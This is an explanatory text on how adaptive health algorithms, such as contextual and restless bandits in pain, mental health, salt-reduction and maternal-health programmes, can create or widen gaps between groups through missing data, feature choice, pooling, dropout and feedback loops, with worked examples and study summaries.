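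Suppose that one point less interference on both questions adds 0.05 to the reward, and that a 45-minute therapist session reduces interference by two points more than an automated call does. For a patient who reports accurately, the session adds 0.10, which is more than the 0.06 that the programme deducts for the therapist's time. For a patient who halves every rating, it seems to add only 0.05, so the algorithm chooses the automated call. (These figures are invented.)

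### When some people's data are missing

Gajane and colleagues, who reanalysed data from the pain programme, warn that the algorithm could perform very differently for men and women if one group answered less reliably. They did not test this, but the risk is clear from how the programme processed its data.

Patients reported even their step counts themselves, reading them off a pedometer and entering them during a daily automated call. The system averaged the answers it received each week. If the days vary independently, an average of two answers will typically be almost twice as far from the true weekly level as an average of seven, so the algorithm would react more to chance variation in patients who often miss calls. If these patients mostly miss calls on their worst days, the average will also make them look healthier than they are.

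Gaps in the data can also change what a measurement means. The programme set a goal of walking 10% more than in the most recent earlier week with data. If a patient had sent no data for a month, the programme compared their walking with what they did a month ago, perhaps before a flare-up of pain.

Designers can fill in each missing value with a typical value from all participants, but this makes people with many missing values look like the majority. They can also mark the values as missing. This is more accurate, but if one group misses more calls, the algorithm can then treat that group differently because of its missing data.

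### Inferring mental health from phone use

Some researchers hope to infer people's state from how they use their phones instead of asking them questions. In *Fairness in Mobile Phone–Based Mental Health Assessment Algorithms*, Park, Arunachalam and colleagues (2022) tried this with ten weeks of data from 34 men and 21 women. They trained five kinds of model on patterns in each person's calls and contacts to predict whether that person scored high or low on a mental health questionnaire.

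| Model | Accuracy for men | Accuracy for women |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 58.7% | 61.9% |
| Support vector machine | 66.0% | 59.6% |
| Logistic regression | 66.6% | 47.4% |
| Nearest neighbours | 70.4% | 49.6% |
| Random forest | 87.2% | 71.3% |

Women fared worse in four of the five models, and in two of those the predictions for women were no better than chance. The random forest, the most accurate model overall, labeled women as being in good mental health at only about 68% of the rate for men. Park and colleagues suspect that the data contained too few women. They also note that men and women use phones differently, so the same number of calls may mean different things.

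The evidence is weaker than the reported p-values imply. They are all below 0.001, but they come from running each model 100 times on the same 55 people. The 16-point gap in the random forest amounts to about three of the 21 women. A simple test that treats each person, rather than each run, as one observation gives a p-value of roughly 0.15. The study is a good reason to check such models by sex, but it can't establish that they generally work worse for women.

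Missing data also affected this study. An earlier analysis of the same data had kept only 45 of the 59 people who completed the survey, because some had skipped other surveys or entered their phone's identification number inconsistently. Park and colleagues recovered some of the excluded people by correcting numbers that were off by one digit. They also measured accuracy against self-reports, so if men play down distress on questionnaires, even a model with perfect accuracy will reproduce that underreporting.

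### How a wrong inference becomes a wrong action

In a just-in-time programme, such an inference becomes the context for the next decision. Karine, Klasnja and colleagues, in *Assessing the Impact of Context Inference Error and Partial Observability*, simulated a walking programme in which the context is whether a person is stressed. It works as follows:

1. A sensor produces a noisy signal of stress.
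2. The software converts the signal into a probability and passes on only the likelier answer, "stressed" or "not stressed".
3. The algorithm sends nothing, a general message, or a message written for one of the two states.
4. A message that fits the person's true state adds up to 200 steps, and a general one up to 50. Both effects shrink as the person gets used to messages. A message for the wrong state adds none.
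5. Each wrong message also raises the risk of disengagement. When the risk reaches its maximum, the person abandons the programme.

When the inference was wrong about 40% of the time, the algorithm earned roughly half as much reward as when it knew the true state.

The simulation did not compare groups, but its rules can be used to work out the effect of unequal error rates. Suppose the algorithm's inference is wrong 10% of the time in group A and 30% of the time in group B, and it always sends the message that fits its inference. Messages are then correct 90% of the time in A and 70% of the time in B. In the harshest version of the simulation, three wrong messages in a row make someone quit. The chance that any given three consecutive messages are all wrong is 0.1% in A and 2.7% in B, which is 27 times as high. A moderate difference in sensor quality could therefore lead to a large difference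 in dropout.

Karine and colleagues partly remedied this by giving the algorithm the probability itself. It then held back tailored messages when the state was uncertain, often sending nothing, and lost fewer people. This raised the total reward when the error rate was below about 30%, but gave no advantage at 41%. It would probably help group B, but B would get fewer tailored messages than A, so an allocation gap would remain. The algorithms learned from at least a thousand simulated courses of up to 50 decisions each, so a real programme with much less data would do worse.

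### The choice of features in the pain programme

Designers also decide which facts about each person, called features, the algorithm gets. Gajane and colleagues used records from the 168 veterans whose sessions an algorithm had chosen in the back-pain trial to examine how this choice affects men and women. Women made up 12.5% of the patients, or about 21 people.

The records contain the reward only for the type of session a patient had, so the team could not replay them with a different algorithm and built a simulator instead. For each of the three session types, the team derived weights that turn a patient's features into an expected reward, then added random noise. It generated extra patients from the average features of men and of women, calculated separately for each week of the programme and each of three clusters of patients, again adding noise.

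The team then ran a contextual bandit called LinUCB on 50,000 simulated interactions and repeated this 100 times. LinUCB chooses the session type with the highest value of

estimated reward + α × uncertainty of the estimate

so it explores by favouring options about which it knows little. The team set α to 0.3. Other values between 0.1 and 1 made no discernible difference to the gap between men and women.

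The first feature set contained all eight features: change in pain, practice of therapy skills, sleep quality, sleep duration, the two interference ratings, success in meeting the step goal, and the session number. The other five sets each omitted at least one of these features, and none of the six sets included gender.

| Features left out | Average reward, men | Average reward, women | Women minus men | p-value | Cohen's d |
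|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.446 | 0.457 | +0.011 | 0.012 | 0.322 |
| Both interference ratings | 0.434 | 0.416 | −0.018 | 0.017 | 0.303 |
| Interference with enjoyment | 0.439 | 0.427 | −0.012 | 0.021 | 0.288 |
| Interference with activity | 0.442 | 0.430 | −0.012 | 0.047 | 0.237 |
| Both sleep features | 0.455 | 0.458 | +0.003 | 0.362 | not given |
| Step goal | 0.439 | 0.426 | −0.013 | 0.025 | 0.278 |

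Women did worse than men with four of the sets, better with the full set, and about equally well when the algorithm had no sleep data. The share of sessions for which the algorithm missed the best option followed the same pattern. With the full set, this share was 12.0% for women and 12.6% for men. Without the interference ratings, it was 16.6% for women and 15.9% for men.

The set without sleep data had the smallest gap and the highest reward for both men and women. So in this simulation, improving fairness did not lower the reward, and giving the algorithm more information did not always improve the results.

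However, the p-values say little about real patients, because the sample behind them is the 100 simulated runs. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by their standard deviation. For the full set, with 100 runs for each gender, the test statistic is

t = d × √(n/2) = 0.322 × √50 ≈ 2.28

which corresponds to the reported p-value of 0.012. With 1,000 runs and the same d, t would be about 7.2 and the p-value far below one in a billion, yet the data would still come from the same 21 or so women. If they were spread evenly over the three clusters, each average for women would rest on about seven people. Another 21 women might well have produced a different pattern. The team also tried other combinations of features and presented the six it found most insightful, which makes a striking pattern more likely.

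Gajane and colleagues call the clinical significance of the differences unclear. The largest difference, 0.018, is equivalent to about a third of a point on both interference ratings. They leave open whether the gap comes from the underlying data or from the algorithm, and they caution that women treated by the veterans' health system differ from other women. The study shows that the choice of features can shift rewards between men and women in a plausible simulation, even when the algorithm has no information about gender. Neither the study nor the trial's good average results establish whether women in the trial got worse care.

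The team also proposed an algorithm that learns which feature set to use. It scores each set half on average reward and half on the gap between men and women, and it can start from clinicians' opinions about which sets are suitable. When those opinions were roughly right, it chose the best set in only about 39% of the first 5,000 interactions, but in 74% of the next 5,000. Each patient had ten weekly sessions, so 5,000 interactions would take 500 patients. In a trial with 168 patients, the algorithm would have used the wrong features most of the time.

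### Why deleting the sensitive attribute does not remove its influence

An algorithm can discriminate by sex or ethnicity even when it has no information about them. The cost score in the previous section discriminated without using race, and the pain simulation produced gaps without using gender.

One reason is that other features carry some of the same information, as missed check-ins could reflect income in the MiWaves example. If 60% of the women in a programme sleep badly but only 30% of the men do, an algorithm that gives therapist sessions to people who sleep badly will give them to twice as large a share of women as of men.

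Deletion can also do harm by forcing the algorithm to use a single estimate for groups that respond differently. Suppose a 45-minute session adds 0.10 to the reward for women but only 0.04 for men, and no other feature separates the two. If 12.5% of patients are women, the algorithm will learn an average effect of

0.125 × 0.10 + 0.875 × 0.04 = 0.0475

After the deduction of 0.06, the session does not seem worth the therapist's time, so everybody gets the automated call. This is the right choice for men by the programme's standard, but each woman misses a session that would have been worth the therapist's time. An algorithm that had data on the patient's gender could have offered her the session.

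This doesn't mean that every algorithm should use gender or ethnicity. With only 21 women, a separate estimate for women would be very uncertain, and the algorithm could easily act on a chance difference. If the groups differ only because a sensor misreads one of them, fixing the sensor is better, as Azarbarzin argues for oximeters. But a programme that leaves a sensitive attribute out of its decisions can still record it for checking. Without that record, nobody could have calculated the last three columns of the table on the pain programme.

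## How learning from past responses can widen a gap

A fixed rule can easily be wrong for a minority, as in the invented example of the women who missed a useful therapist session. An adaptive algorithm has a further problem because its decisions determine which data it gets next. Once it chooses the same action for nearly everybody, it collects very little evidence that the action might be wrong for some people.

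### One average for two groups

Suppose a programme has 1,000 participants. A prompt raises the outcome by 0.10 points for 900 of them and lowers it by 0.10 points for the other 100, who perhaps work nights and lose sleep when their phones buzz. If the algorithm pools everyone, meaning that it estimates a single effect from all the data, it will learn

0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × (−0.10) = +0.08

and prompt everybody. Each round of 1,000 decisions then brings the majority 90 points and costs the minority 10. The average hides the harm.

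The algorithm reaches this conclusion quickly. If the outcome has a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error of the estimated effect after n decisions is

0.5 / √(n × p × (1 − p))

where p is the probability of a prompt. After one round at even odds, this is 0.032. The estimate of 0.08 is then about 2.5 standard errors above zero, so Thompson sampling raises the probability of a prompt to 99.4%. In the next round it will leave, on average, fewer than one of the 100 night workers unprompted. Even an analyst who suspected a problem would have almost nobody to compare them with.

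Designers have good reason to pool data, because estimates for small groups are noisy. Many choose a compromise called partial pooling. Gonzalez, Abbott and colleagues (2025), in *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm*, describe how they used it in LowSalt4Life 2, a trial of an app that helps people with high blood pressure eat less salt. The app can send a notification when the phone detects its owner arriving at a grocery store or restaurant. Each participant starts with a policy learned from everyone, and that policy becomes more personal as the participant's own data accumulate.

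In the example, partial pooling would work roughly like this. Suppose the model assumes that a group's effect typically differs from the overall effect by about 0.05. It then weights the minority's own estimate by

w = 0.05² / (0.05² + s²)

where s is the standard error of that estimate. After 100 minority decisions at even odds, s is 0.10 and w is 0.2, so the combined estimate is 0.2 × (−0.10) + 0.8 × 0.08 = +0.044. The algorithm still thinks prompts help the night workers. The estimate turns negative only after about 320 minority decisions, or about 890 if the algorithm is already prompting them 90% of the time.

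LowSalt4Life 2 uses similarly cautious methods. Its model shrinks complex terms, such as those that let a notification's effect depend on two facts at once, more strongly towards zero than simple ones. It includes age and gender only if the participants vary enough in them. When a context is missing from the data, the app uses an average over other contexts or the nearest one, so "cold" weather may be treated as "cool" until someone has shopped in the cold. These are reasonable ways to keep an algorithm from failing during a trial, but they all treat people about whom little is known as similar to everyone else, which is wrong for the night workers.

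### Small groups and shrinking exploration

The obvious remedy is to give the algorithm a separate estimate for the minority. How much data it then needs depends on how evenly it randomises. For a conventional test at the 5% level with 80% power, and with independent decisions, the number of minority decisions is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5² / (0.10² × p × (1 − p))

At even odds of a prompt, this comes to about 785. If the algorithm already prompts 90% of the time, the number rises to about 2,180, because the comparison depends on the few decisions without a prompt.

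Thompson sampling changes the probability of a prompt before a result is statistically significant. After 100 decisions for the night-working minority, each with a 50% chance of a prompt, the estimated effect of prompting them is typically one standard error below zero, and the probability of a prompt drops to 16%. But in about one programme in six, the estimate would be positive by chance. The algorithm would then prompt the night workers more often and collect less of the evidence that could correct the mistake.

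When an algorithm has more data on one group than another, it can treat the first group more often even if both respond identically. Suppose a prompt improves the outcome by 0.10 in both groups. After one round in which everyone has an even chance of being prompted, a typical estimate is three standard errors above zero for the majority and one for the minority. Thompson sampling then prompts the majority 99.9% of the time and the minority 84% of the time. This gap closes as data accumulate, but a short trial may end before it does.

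### What limits on the probabilities protect and cost

Limits on the probability of sending a prompt let the algorithm keep comparing what happens with and without one. MiWaves keeps this probability between 0.2 and 0.8. LowSalt4Life 2 sends notifications with probability 0.8 for the first two months and caps the probability at 0.95 after that, partly so that the algorithm keeps exploring.

The table shows the effect of a constant chance of a prompt in the example, until the minority has supplied enough decisions. The last column compares the majority's gains with what it would have gained if prompted every time.

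| Chance of a prompt | Minority decisions needed | Points the minority loses meanwhile | Points the majority misses meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 785 | 39 | 353 |
| 80% | 1,230 | 98 | 221 |
| 90% | 2,180 | 196 | 196 |
| 95% | 4,130 | 392 | 186 |

Moving from 50% to 90% makes the harm to the minority five times as large, because the algorithm needs more decisions and prompts more often in each of them. The majority's loss falls by less than half. Of the four options, 80% has the lowest total harm. Gonzalez and colleagues expected only two to four decision points per person per week. At three a week, 100 people would need about four weeks to supply enough decisions at 80%, but almost 14 weeks at 95%.

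Limits still reduce the benefit after the algorithm has found the right answer. With limits of 0.1 and 0.9, the majority gains 81 points a round and the minority loses 1. The total is 80, the same as when the programme prompted everybody, but the minority then lost 10 points. With the wider margins of MiWaves, the minority loses 2 points and the total is only 70, so a team interested only in the total would do better to prompt everybody.

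Exploration can itself be unfair. *Multi-disciplinary fairness considerations in machine learning for clinical trials* (2022) warns that some subgroups may bear more of its burden, since exploring often means giving people something that turns out to be worse. It adds that refusing to explore slows learning and can be unfair too, because it leaves too little known about some people. In the example, exploration spares the night workers some harmful prompts, but if prompts helped them, they would miss a helpful one each time the algorithm withheld a prompt to explore.

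Other people's data can also change which options the algorithm explores. *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (2018) measures this by running the same algorithm with and without the majority and comparing how much reward the minority loses. *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* (2021) sets out an example from that paper, which translates into health terms like this:

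1. Group A can receive only text messages, group C only voice messages, and group B either. B and C together are the minority.
2. For group B, the algorithm picks whichever option has less data so far.
3. Without group A, most of the data would be about voice messages, so B would get texts.
4. Group A is larger than C. When it joins, texts have more data, so B gets voice messages.

Adding A leaves B worse off if voice messages work less well, but better off if texts work less well. Sharing an algorithm with a large majority therefore doesn't always harm a minority.

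A fairness rule can also make an algorithm explore. *Optimal Learning in Fairness-Aware Contextual Bandits* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) requires that people with similar contexts have similar chances of an action. Since the probability cannot jump from 0 to 1 between two nearly identical people, the algorithm has to randomise for everyone near the point where the better action changes. This gives it data on both actions, but it also means the algorithm sometimes chooses the worse one.

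### An experiment on stored data

In *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits*, Guo, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested whether maximising total reward widens gaps between groups. "Offline" means the algorithm learns a policy from stored records, without trying anything on new people.

Three of their four datasets did not start out as records of decisions. They were public datasets for prediction tasks, which the researchers converted. In the drug dataset, the task is to predict how recently someone used a drug from demographic details and psychological test scores, with four possible answers. The conversion works as follows:

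1. The person's details become the context, and each possible answer becomes an action.
2. A simple policy picks an answer. In the main version, it picks completely at random.
3. The reward is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The algorithm learns nothing about the answers that the policy did not pick.
4. The algorithm uses these records to find the policy with the highest average reward.

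The gap is the difference between two groups in average reward. These are the results when the records came from random answers:

| Task and groups compared | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| Drug use, men and women | 0.021 | 0.089 |
| Drug use, by education | 0.006 | 0.086 |
| Income, men and women | 0.003 | 0.165 |
| Income, white and non-white | 0.002 | 0.084 |
| Exam grades, by parents' education | 0.021 | 0.138 |

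Both groups gained in every case, but one gained more than the other, so every gap grew. In the comparison of men and women on drug use, for example, the average reward rose from 0.252 to 0.515 for one group and from 0.231 to 0.426 for the other.

The set-up also made it hard for gaps to shrink. When a policy guesses at random among four answers, it is right about a quarter of the time for any group, so the gap starts near zero. Guo and colleagues repeated the test with records from a policy that gave one fixed answer 90% of the time, which made some gaps large from the start. Four of the five gaps still grew, but the education gap in the drug data fell from 0.131 to 0.072. The reward in all these tests is a correct guess about a person, so the results mainly show that some groups are easier to predict than others and provide little evidence about who benefits from a treatment.

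One of their datasets is much closer to a health programme. It contains about 320,000 records of reminders to collect a prescription, and the algorithm chooses among 12 times for sending them. The success rate in the records was 0.73 for women and 0.69 for men. The policy with the highest estimated total reward raised these to 0.80 and 0.73, so the gap grew from 0.04 to 0.07. (A version with a limit on the gap did nearly as well for women and better for men.)

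These figures are estimates, because nobody ran the new policy. In the stored data, reminders went out as soon as the medicine was ready, and the researchers treated this timing as if it were random. If prescriptions ready in the evening tend to belong to different patients from those ready in the morning, the estimates could be inaccurate. The study is good evidence that maximising a total *can* widen a gap without any ill intent, but weak evidence about how often or how much this happens in practice.

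### When badly served people leave

In these tests the records were fixed. In a running programme, the policy also affects who stays to supply more data.

Suppose the programme with the night workers makes one decision a week, and each week 20% of the remaining night workers and 5% of the remaining other participants quit. After ten weeks, about 11 of the 100 night workers and 539 of the 900 others are left. Night workers' share of the participants has fallen from 10% to 2%, and the pooled effect of a prompt has risen from 0.08 to 0.096. The programme appears to be getting better, although prompts are no more helpful to anyone than at the start.

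A separate estimate for the night workers might not help. They would supply 100 decisions in the first week, 80 in the second, 64 in the third, and so on, but never more than 500 in total, and the estimate needs 785 even at 50:50 odds. Those who stay probably mind the prompts least, so their data would also understate the harm.

Some programmes keep people who have left in the data and record their reward as 0, as happens when the reward measures engagement. This also hides the problem, because someone who has deleted the app scores 0 with or without a prompt, which makes prompts look useless rather than harmful for that person. If all 100 night workers left, the pooled effect would be 0.09.

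An algorithm can also lose what it learned about people who have left. *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* (2025) discusses "catastrophic forgetting", in which a system overwrites earlier learning as it learns from new data. If the night workers joined and left early, later updates could erase the little that the algorithm had learned about them.

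The simulation by Karine and colleagues included people who quit after wrong messages, but it did not compare groups. The argument about selective dropout is therefore based on reasoning rather than data, but it is easy to check in any programme that records who leaves and what they received beforehand.

### When a prediction changes the outcome

Dropout is an example of a feedback loop, in which a system's decisions change the data from which it or its successor learns. *A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* (2018) described loops that amplify bias as "not yet observed in healthcare", though researchers had noted them in predictive policing. Most evidence since then comes from intensive care and from prediction models that staff retrain occasionally.

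Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, distinguish two kinds of feedback loop. In a self-fulfilling prophecy, a prediction brings about the outcome it predicts. In their hypothetical example, a model gives patients who have had a stem-cell transplant a 9% chance of survival. The hospital doesn't offer a machine that takes over the work of the lungs to patients whose chance is below 10%, so these patients don't get it, and more of them die. When staff retrain the model on these deaths, the predicted chance falls to 0%. The machine may have improved in the meantime, but the hospital can't learn this from its own transplant patients, because none of them are on it.

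This kind of harm is hard to notice because the model looks accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* describes exactly when a model can harm patients and still predict well after it is put into use. It also finds that a drop in accuracy may be a sign that the model is helping patients.

In the other kind of loop, a model's success distorts the data it later learns from. The model predicts that a patient's blood pressure is about to collapse, the staff treat the patient, and the collapse never happens. The record now contains a patient with every danger sign and a good outcome. A model trained on many such records will underestimate how dangerous the signs are.

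Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated this with the records of 130,000 intensive care patients at two hospital systems. For their test of retraining, they split one set of records into ten periods and proceeded like this:

1. They trained a model on the first period to predict death.
2. They applied it to the next period and assumed that, for a certain share of the patients it correctly flagged, doctors acted on the warning and prevented the death. They changed those patients' records from "died" to "survived".
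3. They retrained the model, set its alarm threshold to catch 90% of deaths, and measured its performance.
4. They repeated this for the remaining periods and kept all the changed records.

When warnings prevented 5% of the correctly predicted deaths, the model's specificity (the share of survivors it correctly left unflagged) fell from 0.44 to 0.27 after one retraining, a large drop for so few changed records. However, Vaid and colleagues also report large swings in performance between periods, so the average over all retrainings is probably a better guide. That average fell from 0.60 to 0.48 when warnings prevented 5% of those deaths and to 0.41 when they prevented half. In the published version, the model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one retraining, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023).

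Using one model can also make the data less useful for training another. Vaid and colleagues simulated the use of a model that predicts kidney injury, which can lead to death. Preventing injuries also prevented some deaths, and a mortality model trained on the resulting records performed worse. Marking or removing the patients whose care had changed only partly fixed the problem. Vaid recommends in Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* that health systems track everyone whose care a prediction has influenced.

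The headline results are for all patients together, so the effect of such loops on a gap has to be inferred. A loop can widen or narrow a gap, depending on its kind. Suppose doctors act on warnings more often for patients in group A than for those in group B. More patients in A who show danger signs will then survive, and the retrained model will underestimate A's risk. This loop would hurt the group that had been better served, whereas a self-fulfilling prophecy hurts the group that was already getting less care.

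### What hospitals have observed

The best hospital evidence comes from an intensive care unit in Bern, where Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025), in *A global log for medical AI*, recorded every prediction of a warning system over 114 days and 212 admissions. The system predicts circulatory failure, among other things, partly from the level of lactate in the blood. The chance of a lactate test was 74% in the four hours after an alarm, compared with 60% in randomly chosen control periods. So the alarms may have led staff to collect more of the data the system relies on. But a patient's visible decline could also have triggered both the alarm and the test, and Noori and colleagues do not claim to have shown a causal effect.

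They also found that the predicted risk fell from 0.18 to 0.01 as the last lactate result went from less than 2 hours old to more than 22, even in patients whose circulation failed within the next eight hours. The system seems to treat a recent test as a sign that somebody is worried. Together, the two findings suggest a possible loop in which patients who get few tests get low scores, which raise no alarms, so they get fewer tests. Any group that staff tested less often would be at a disadvantage. The system was less accurate for women than for men, but there were only 64 women, and the study did not link this difference to testing.

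In Scotland, a feedback loop could in principle affect almost the whole population. The SPARRA score, in use since 2006, estimates each patient's risk of emergency admission, and general practitioners can see it and may act on it. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* (Liley, Bohner and colleagues, 2024) describes a new version built from records for 2013 to 2018, when the previous version was in use. If a doctor kept a high-risk patient out of hospital during that period, the new model learned from a record showing no admission. Liley and colleagues discuss how to update such scores safely, but they do not estimate how many admissions the previous version prevented.

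Poor performance after launch does not prove a feedback loop. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four clinical systems that nobody retrained or adjusted, and the reliability of all four drifted. The drift coincided with changes in hospital routines, such as which data were available and how late they arrived.

An adaptive algorithm that records its own actions has some protection against mistaking a prompt's success for a sign that the prompt wasn't needed. It compares moments with and without a prompt, so a good outcome after a prompt counts in favour of prompting. A model that ignores treatment would count the same outcome as a sign of low risk. An adaptive algorithm can still prompt too little, however, if its measure of success stops reflecting people's behaviour. LowSalt4Life 2 rewards its algorithm when a person opens the app within 30 minutes of arriving at a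 shop or restaurant. Gonzalez and colleagues point out that people who have learned to choose low-salt food may no longer need to open the app, so the algorithm may send them too few reminders. They accepted this because people also tire of notifications. If one group learned to choose low-salt food sooner than another, its reminders would probably decrease sooner as well.

### When adaptation helps the minority

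The alternative to an adaptive algorithm is often a fixed rule, which can be worse. Suppose a trial finds the average effect of +0.08 and the health service decides to prompt everyone. The night workers will lose 10 points in every round. Because everyone gets a prompt, the mistake can't be detected from later data. An algorithm with a separate estimate for night workers and firm limits would detect it within a few rounds.

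A simulation by Gonzalez and colleagues indirectly supports this. They compared their algorithm with a simpler one that could learn only a single effect of a notification in each phase of the study. The simpler algorithm did slightly better when the true effect was the same in every context, but much worse when the effect depended on things like the time of day. Ignoring real differences therefore hurt performance more than looking for differences that did not exist. The simulation left out age and gender, though, so it does not show how well their algorithm would do for a small demographic group.

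Adaptation is likely to discover that a group responds differently if:

- the model can give the group its own effect, either through a recorded characteristic or through personal estimates;
- the probabilities stay well away from 0 and 1 until the group has supplied enough decisions;
- the group's members stay in the programme, or the programme follows up those who leave;
- the reward registers the harm. (If the night workers opened the app each time it woke them, an engagement reward would count the prompts as a success.)

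If one of these fails, more data may only make the algorithm more certain of a policy that suits the majority.

The second condition is hard to meet in a small trial. In a trial the size of MiWaves, a minority of 10% would be about 12 people, who would supply about 720 decisions. That is just short of the 785 needed at even odds and well short of the 1,230 needed at 80%. Decisions about the same 12 people are also not fully independent, so the real requirement would be higher. Personal estimates would not make up for the shortage, because each participant has only 60 decision points. The trial's upper limit of 0.8 could limit the harm to a minority, but the trial would probably end before the algorithm had reliably learned that the minority was different.

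## Sharing out a limited number of human calls

Phone prompts cost almost nothing to send, so sending one to a MiWaves participant doesn't leave fewer for anyone else. But when health workers can't call everyone, calling one person means not calling another. A gap between groups can then arise even if calls help everybody and the algorithm's estimates are right.

The best-documented case is SAHELI, which works inside mMitra, a programme of the Indian non-profit ARMMAN. mMitra sends pregnant women and new mothers automated voice messages about health. About 90% of the women live below the World Bank's poverty line, and about 22% drop out within three months. Health workers therefore phone some of the women to encourage them and fix practical problems, such as messages that arrive at a bad time. Verma, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Impact of Mobile Health Programs*, describe how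 SAHELI decides whom to phone. At the time, about 20,000 women enrolled each month and the staff could make 1,000 calls a week, so even if nobody got a second call, they could reach only a little over a fifth of the women.

### How SAHELI ranks the women

SAHELI uses a restless bandit, a model for choosing which few of many people get a scarce resource each week. The name refers to the fact that people's situations keep changing whether or not anyone helps them. It works like this:

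1. Each week, a woman counts as "engaging" if she listened to at least one message for more than 30 seconds, and otherwise as "not engaging". These are the two states. The reward is 1 for each engaging woman and 0 for each of the others.
2. Transition probabilities describe how likely a woman is to be engaging next week, given her state this week and whether she gets a call.
3. No woman gets enough calls for the team to estimate these probabilities from her record alone. The team therefore sorted past participants into 20 clusters, according to how their listening changed when nobody called them, and pooled the data within each cluster.
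4. A new woman has no record, so the software assigns her to a cluster by demographic features such as age, education and income.
5. The software calculates a priority score, the Whittle index, for each cluster and state. This gives 40 possible scores.
6. Each week it ranks the women by score, and health workers phone those at the top. A woman who has had a call then has to wait 12 weeks, because the team found that calling again after three weeks worked less well.

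The probabilities come from past data and stay fixed until someone retrains the model. SAHELI responds to each woman's latest behaviour, but it does not keep changing its rule as MiWaves does.

The fourth step is the weakest. When the team predicted transition probabilities from demographic features, the average error was 0.40, while guessing 0.5 for everyone could never be off by more than 0.5. Using a woman's first six weeks of listening instead gave an error of 0.38 but grouped the women into fewer clusters, so the team kept the demographic features. Two women who have both stopped listening can therefore get different scores if one has had more schooling.

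### The Whittle index

Suppose the planner earns an imaginary bonus λ for every week in which a woman does not get a call. If λ is very large, it is never worth calling her. The Whittle index is the smallest bonus that makes calling and not calling equally good:

W(s) = the smallest λ for which Q(s, no call) = Q(s, call)

Here s is the woman's state and Q is the total reward, including bonuses, that the planner can expect from her over time. The method is popular because it scores each woman separately, and finding the best plan for thousands of women jointly would take far too much computing.

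The formula becomes simple if a call only matters for women who have stopped listening and a week of listening next year counts as much as one now. (SAHELI gives later weeks less weight.) Let r be the chance that a woman returns next week without a call, c the chance that she returns with one, and s the chance that she keeps listening once she has returned. Then

W = (c − r) / (1 − s + r)

This is the number of extra weeks of listening to expect from a call. Here are three invented women who have all stopped listening:

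| | Returns without a call | Returns with a call | Keeps listening | Weeks she listens if nobody ever calls | Whittle index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman A | 10% | 40% | 80% | 33% | 1.00 |
| Woman B | 50% | 80% | 80% | 71% | 0.43 |
| Woman C | 10% | 40% | 50% | 17% | 0.50 |

A call raises each woman's chance of listening next week by 30 percentage points. B scores low because she would probably start listening again without a call. C scores low because the call's effect soon wears off, perhaps because she shares a phone with her husband and often can't use it. If only one call is available, A gets it, although C listens least.

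SAHELI's calls go to the people whose listening is expected to increase the most if they are called. This is not quite the same as "those who need this call the most", which is how one health worker described the recipients to interviewers.

### What the trials found

*Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Mate, Madaan and colleagues, 2021) describes the pilot, which randomly assigned 23,003 women to three groups. For seven weeks, the Whittle index determined who got calls in one group, and women in another got calls in the order they had enrolled. Each of these groups got about 225 calls a week. The third group got no calls unless a woman asked for one.

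The researchers counted "engagement drops", the net number of weeks of listening lost compared with the start. The group without calls had 1,944. Calling by the index prevented 622, or 32% (p = 0.044), while calling in order of enrolment prevented 101, or 5% (p = 0.74). So the policy that treated everyone alike had no detectable effect, which is a serious argument for ranking. The direct comparison between the two policies was less conclusive (p = 0.098). The index group gained about 0.4 weeks of listening per call within the study period.

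The index achieved this by being selective. In the first week, all its calls went to women who were not listening, compared with 64% of the calls made in order of enrolment. Its calls reached only 4 of the pilot's 40 clusters, while those made in order of enrolment reached 20.

After deployment, Verma and colleagues followed 5,000 women under SAHELI for 12 weeks and compared them with another 5,000 who got no calls. SAHELI reduced engagement drops by 30.5%. Together, the women under SAHELI listened to 60,000 more seconds of messages, an average of 12 seconds per woman, including those in that group who got no call.

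The project later adopted decision-focused learning, which trains the model to produce the ranking that leads to the most total listening, rather than to predict the probabilities as accurately as possible. *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026), a review of the whole project, reports a trial with 9,000 women in which this method reduced engagement drops by 31%, compared with 10% for the older method. In principle, such training may do little to correct errors about women far from the top of the list. By the time the project ended in 2025, SAHELI had served more than 350,000 mothers.

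It is less clear whether the calls improve health. Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Listenership*, interviewed women after they had given birth. In the first two of three cohorts, 31% of women who had answered a call were still taking calcium, compared with 24% of similar women in the control group (p = 0.041). For iron, the figures were 28% and 23% (p = 0.098). Women who had answered a call also had higher scores on a question about the baby's birth weight. But the survey had 23 questions, most showed no clear difference, and the third cohort showed no significant effect. Women who answer the phone may also be more conscientious to begin with. The researchers matched the two groups by Whittle index, which may not remove that difference.

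### The fairness check

ARMMAN wanted SAHELI to favour women with less education and lower incomes. After deployment, Verma and colleagues compared the women selected for calls with everyone enrolled, and the differences were in line with that aim. Women with no formal schooling made up 5.5% of those selected and 2.8% of those enrolled, so they were about twice as likely to be selected as the average woman. Families earning 5,000 to 10,000 rupees a month made up almost 40% of those selected and about 30% of those enrolled.

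Nobody had programmed the algorithm to do this. These women seem to have been in clusters where the model predicted that calls would work well, so retraining the model could reverse the pattern. The team left it to future work to build such a preference into the algorithm's objective.

The check also compares who was selected, not who benefited. In the coaching example, group B needed twice as many messages as group A to gain the same amount. Women without schooling could similarly need more calls to gain as much as other women.

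Researchers can use the group without calls to measure the benefit at each level of education, but the numbers are small. If 2.8% of each group had no schooling, that would be 140 women with SAHELI and 140 without. The difference between their listening rates in any one week would have a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so only a large benefit would be detectable.

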